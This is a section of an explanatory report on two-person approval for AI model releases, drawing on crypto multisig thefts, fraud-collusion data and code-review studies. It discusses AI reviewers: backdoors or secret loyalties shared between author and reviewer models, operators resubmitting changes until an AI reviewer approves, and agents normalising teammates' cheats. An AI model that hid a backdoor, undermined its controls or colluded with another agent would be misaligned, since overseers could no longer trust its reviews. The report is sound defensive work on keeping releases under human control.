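If the lab keeps its weights encrypted, it could fairly easily extend a two-party rule for access to cover releases. It could split the decryption key with Shamir's method and have the approvers' systems contribute their shares only for a machine that presents a valid D. This would control both copying and release, at least until the weights were decrypted. Without such a system, the cloud company can refuse any D that lacks the head of safety's own signature, and it should get the public key for that signature directly from the head of safety.

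## When have several approvers approved the wrong thing?

Cryptocurrency companies have long relied on threshold approval. Many keep money in multi-signature wallets, which pay out only after a set number of people or computers have signed. The payments appear on public ledgers, so investigators can see what the signers signed and how much thieves took. In four large thefts, the attackers obtained every required signature, in one case through a single infected computer.

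| Theft | Signatures required | What the attackers needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | Access to one company's systems, and a permission that nobody had revoked | About $625 million |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Malware on three developers' computers | About $50 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | At least 3 | One infected computer at a software supplier | About $1.46 billion |
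| Drift Protocol, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two misled signers | About $280 million |

Nobody counts the thefts that threshold rules prevented, so these cases show how such rules fail but not how often.

### Deceived approvers

The thieves who robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, didn't need to steal a signing key. Bybit's staff prepared and signed transfers through a web page run by another company, Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security company Sygnia, which traced the theft to the computer of a developer at Safe. The attack went as follows:

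1. The attackers used the developer's access to put a malicious script on Safe's web page. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.
2. The script acted only on Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers noticed nothing.
3. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer. The page showed them that transfer but asked them to sign something else.
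4. At least three people signed. According to the security company NCC Group, they were handing control of the wallet to the attackers.
5. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's page two minutes after the theft, as Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports.

Communications of the ACM puts the loss at $1.46 billion. Every signature was valid, and additional signers looking at the same page would probably have signed too. The example lab would be vulnerable to the same attack if the head of safety and the release manager both read D through the same internal web tool.

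At Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, the attackers collected signatures and used them later. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could transfer control of the platform. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire within a couple of minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signature valid until someone uses it. According to BlockSec, a security company, the attackers got two council members to sign transactions that would transfer control, probably by disguising what the transactions did.

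The research company Four Pillars dates the preparations to 23 March 2026. Drift replaced most of its council on 27 March, for unrelated reasons. Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that four of the five members were new. By 30 March the attackers had a signature from the new council as well. On 1 April they used two transactions in quick succession to take control. They then listed a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price and withdrew real assets against it. Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). BlockSec worked mainly from public ledger data, before Drift had published a full account, so what the two members saw is less certain than what they signed.

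The attackers did have to mislead two people, as the rule required. But Drift's rule had no delay after the second signature, so the other three members had no chance to object. The example lab could have its gate wait a day after the last signature on D and notify every approver in the meantime. Since any one approver can withdraw a model, one attentive person could then stop a bad release. The lab should also set a deadline for completing each approval, and cancel unfinished ones whenever an approver changes.

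### Captured approvers

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawing money from Ronin required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that check its transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so once attackers had broken into the company's systems, they needed only one more signature.

The attackers got the signature from a validator that belonged to Axie DAO, a community organisation connected with the game. According to Sky Mavis's explanation, relayed by The Verge Today, the company had set up a shortcut in November 2021 to cope with a rush of users, which could be used to obtain Axie DAO's signature. Sky Mavis stopped using the shortcut in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attackers withdrew about $625 million. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether,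 according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

Sky Mavis said it would raise the threshold to eight of nine, Fortune (2022) reported. An attacker who held the company's four validators would then need four of the other five. But any two offline or uncooperative validators could block every withdrawal. Sky Mavis could instead have kept the threshold at five signatures and required them to come from at least three organisations. That rule would have stopped this attack, because the attackers had captured validators from only two organisations. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) mentions a plan for 100 validators, which would help only if enough separate organisations ran them.

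The example lab should likewise count the separate people and systems an attacker would have to compromise, not the keys on the list. Temporary permission to sign for an absent colleague should expire automatically.

At Radiant Capital, a lending platform where any three of eleven signers could approve a transaction, attackers infected signers' separate computers. The security company Halborn puts the loss at $53 million and argues that the large pool of signers made the attack easier, because the attackers could try eleven people and needed only three. If each signer independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, a three-of-eleven rule would fail about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.12% for three of five.

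However, the infections weren't independent. Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses* reports that Radiant hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. According to Radiant's account of the findings, developers passed one another a file that supposedly came from a former contractor who wanted comments on it. One convincing message therefore reached several signers through colleagues they trusted.

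OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* quotes the well-known developer bantg as saying that the signers used different combinations of operating systems and wallets and simulated every transaction before signing. But their infected computers showed them a harmless transaction while their signing devices signed one that gave away control of the funds. Using different equipment doesn't help much if the attackers can infect all of it.

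### Colluding approvers

Approvers can also cooperate in the wrongdoing. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), almost half of the cases involved more than one culprit.

| Number of culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
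| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and counted only finished investigations that had identified the culprits with reasonable certainty. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The sample therefore favours large frauds and leaves out undiscovered ones, so these figures don't show that half of all workplace fraud is collusive. The losses also don't prove that accomplices make a fraud bigger, since a big fraud may need more people.

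Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat one approver's honesty as independent of another's. A dishonest approver can look for a willing colleague and will probably know whom to ask. By stopping people from acting alone, a two-person rule may also increase the share of successful frauds that involve collusion.

An approver from outside the company is harder to recruit, but can still be recruited. ACFE reports that 29% of the accomplices were vendors and 11% were customers, and that median losses were higher when vendors or customers took part than when the accomplices were fellow employees. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, far more than any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. The example lab should therefore give staff a way to report a suspicious approval to someone other than the approvers.

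All these people wanted money. An engineer who plants a backdoor out of ideology or under threat may find it harder to recruit an accomplice, or a foreign intelligence service may choose one for them. No comparable data exist on sabotage at AI companies.

### Inattentive approvers

An honest approver with an uncompromised computer may still approve something harmful because they didn't look closely or didn't recognise the problem. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test this on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), they used false names to send the kernel's maintainers small patches that fixed one problem while introducing another.

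The paper reported on three such patches, too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a flaw. The researchers said they warned the maintainers in time to keep the flaws out of the kernel. The result is disputed, because the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later investigated and concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch.

The experiment is better known for the argument over its ethics. The researchers said they were studying the review process rather than people, and their university's ethics board had decided the work wasn't research on human subjects. The maintainers replied that the researchers had deceived them and wasted their time without asking. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers then had to recheck more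 than 400 of the university's earlier patches. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) paid 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers didn't reliably find more. These developers knew to look for security problems, but an approver reading a routine release usually isn't looking for them.

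In *Less Is More* (Braz et al., 2022), 150 developers reviewed a code change that contained vulnerabilities. Asking developers to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement.

The example lab can apply this finding with little effort. Its approval form could replace the "approve" button with the question "What in this configuration could make the model refuse fewer harmful requests?" The lab could also occasionally send approvers a record with a deliberate mistake, such as a digest of the wrong weights, and see who signs it. To avoid a dispute like the one in Minnesota, it should tell approvers about these tests in advance and have the gate reject the test records.

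### Can an AI agent be the second approver?

AI agents don't get tired of reading routine changes, and they can find flaws that people miss, as Chainguard's testing system did in Sigstore. A lab may want an AI agent to review changes made by its engineers or by another agent. SLSA's strictest source level requires two humans, so the agent wouldn't count as a second party. That rule has good practical reasons, which depend on what the author and the reviewer share.

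| What they share | How one failure could affect both |
|---|---|
| Model | A backdoor or secret loyalty in the model that wrote the change is also in the model that reviews it |
| Prompt or background documents | A false description of the change misleads both |
| Operator | The person who runs both can change the reviewer's instructions or repeat the review |

An operator may be able to get a harmful change approved without altering the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects the change 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who can submit it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. To prevent this, the lab would have to record every attempt and let the first rejection stand until a person has looked into it.

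Using a different company's model removes some of these shared weaknesses, but not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The study used ordinary test questions, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models would miss the same backdoor.

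Agents that work together might also influence one another. A reviewing agent that has seen a teammate's shortcut accepted could start to treat such shortcuts as normal. Reviewing agents should therefore start each review afresh, without access to the authors' conversations or to a history of accepted work that may include cheats.

The example lab could let an AI reviewer block a release but not count its approval towards the threshold. The lab would then benefit from any problems a good reviewer finds, and would still need as many human approvals as before if someone corrupted the reviewer. People might check less carefully because the AI has already looked, but the lab could reduce that risk by having them record their decisions before they see the reviewer's.

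### Approvers who check for themselves

After the Bybit theft, the security company Hacken called for an end to "blind signing", in which people sign without a clear display of what they are signing. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* similarly argues that in the Radiant case, a clean second device that decoded the transaction would have shown that it transferred ownership. QuillAudits hasn't been able to test this on the actual transaction because it lacks the full details, but the reasoning is sound as long as the second device is clean.

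At the example lab, each approver could have a small computer used only for approvals, with checking software from a different source than the lab's web tool. The computer would fetch W, E and the serving configuration, compute their digests, and display D in plain words before signing it. It should also highlight what has changed since the last approval, because few people would notice one missing filter in a long configuration. This would stop an attack like the one on Bybit, but it wouldn't show whether the score in E is true.

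An approver could check the score by running their own test. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but a dishonest evaluator wrote 98.8% in E. The approver sends the model 100 new requests of the same kind and objects if it complies with four or more. This would expose the false score more than 99% of the time, and the approver would wrongly object to a true score of 98.8% about 3% of the time. If the model's real rate were 97%, just below the pass mark, the same test would expose the false score only about 35% of the time. Reliably catching a lie that small would take a test closer in size to the original 1,000 requests.

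The approver must choose the requests and obtain the weights independently. If the evaluator's team runs the test for the approver, the second result may come from the same altered system as the first. Approvers who lack the skill or time could delegate the test to someone who doesn't report to the head of evaluation.

### Assessors from outside the company

An approver from another organisation has a different employer and usually different computers. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require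 METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

When METR first reported under this arrangement, Anthropic left it free to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

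METR was also free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo adds that it may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's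 own alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics say this is less than OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-level access, and that the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI hired them voluntarily.

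Both companies' terms cover what assessors can see and publish, but neither company appears to require an assessor's signature to release a model. An assessor who finds a serious problem can warn the company and, within the limits on publication, the public.

The example lab could give an outside assessor that power by adding the assessor's public key to the cloud company's verifier policy. The assessor would need a computer that the lab doesn't manage. Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is sensible for protecting secrets, but if an assessor checked digests on such a machine, an administrator who could alter what employees see might be able to alter what the assessor sees too.

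The assessor may also be unwilling to approve a release based on partial access. It could instead sign a narrower record, stating that it ran its own test on the weights with digest 7c1e... and giving their score. The cloud company could require that record alongside D, and the assessor wouldn't have to vouch for anything it hadn't been allowed to see.
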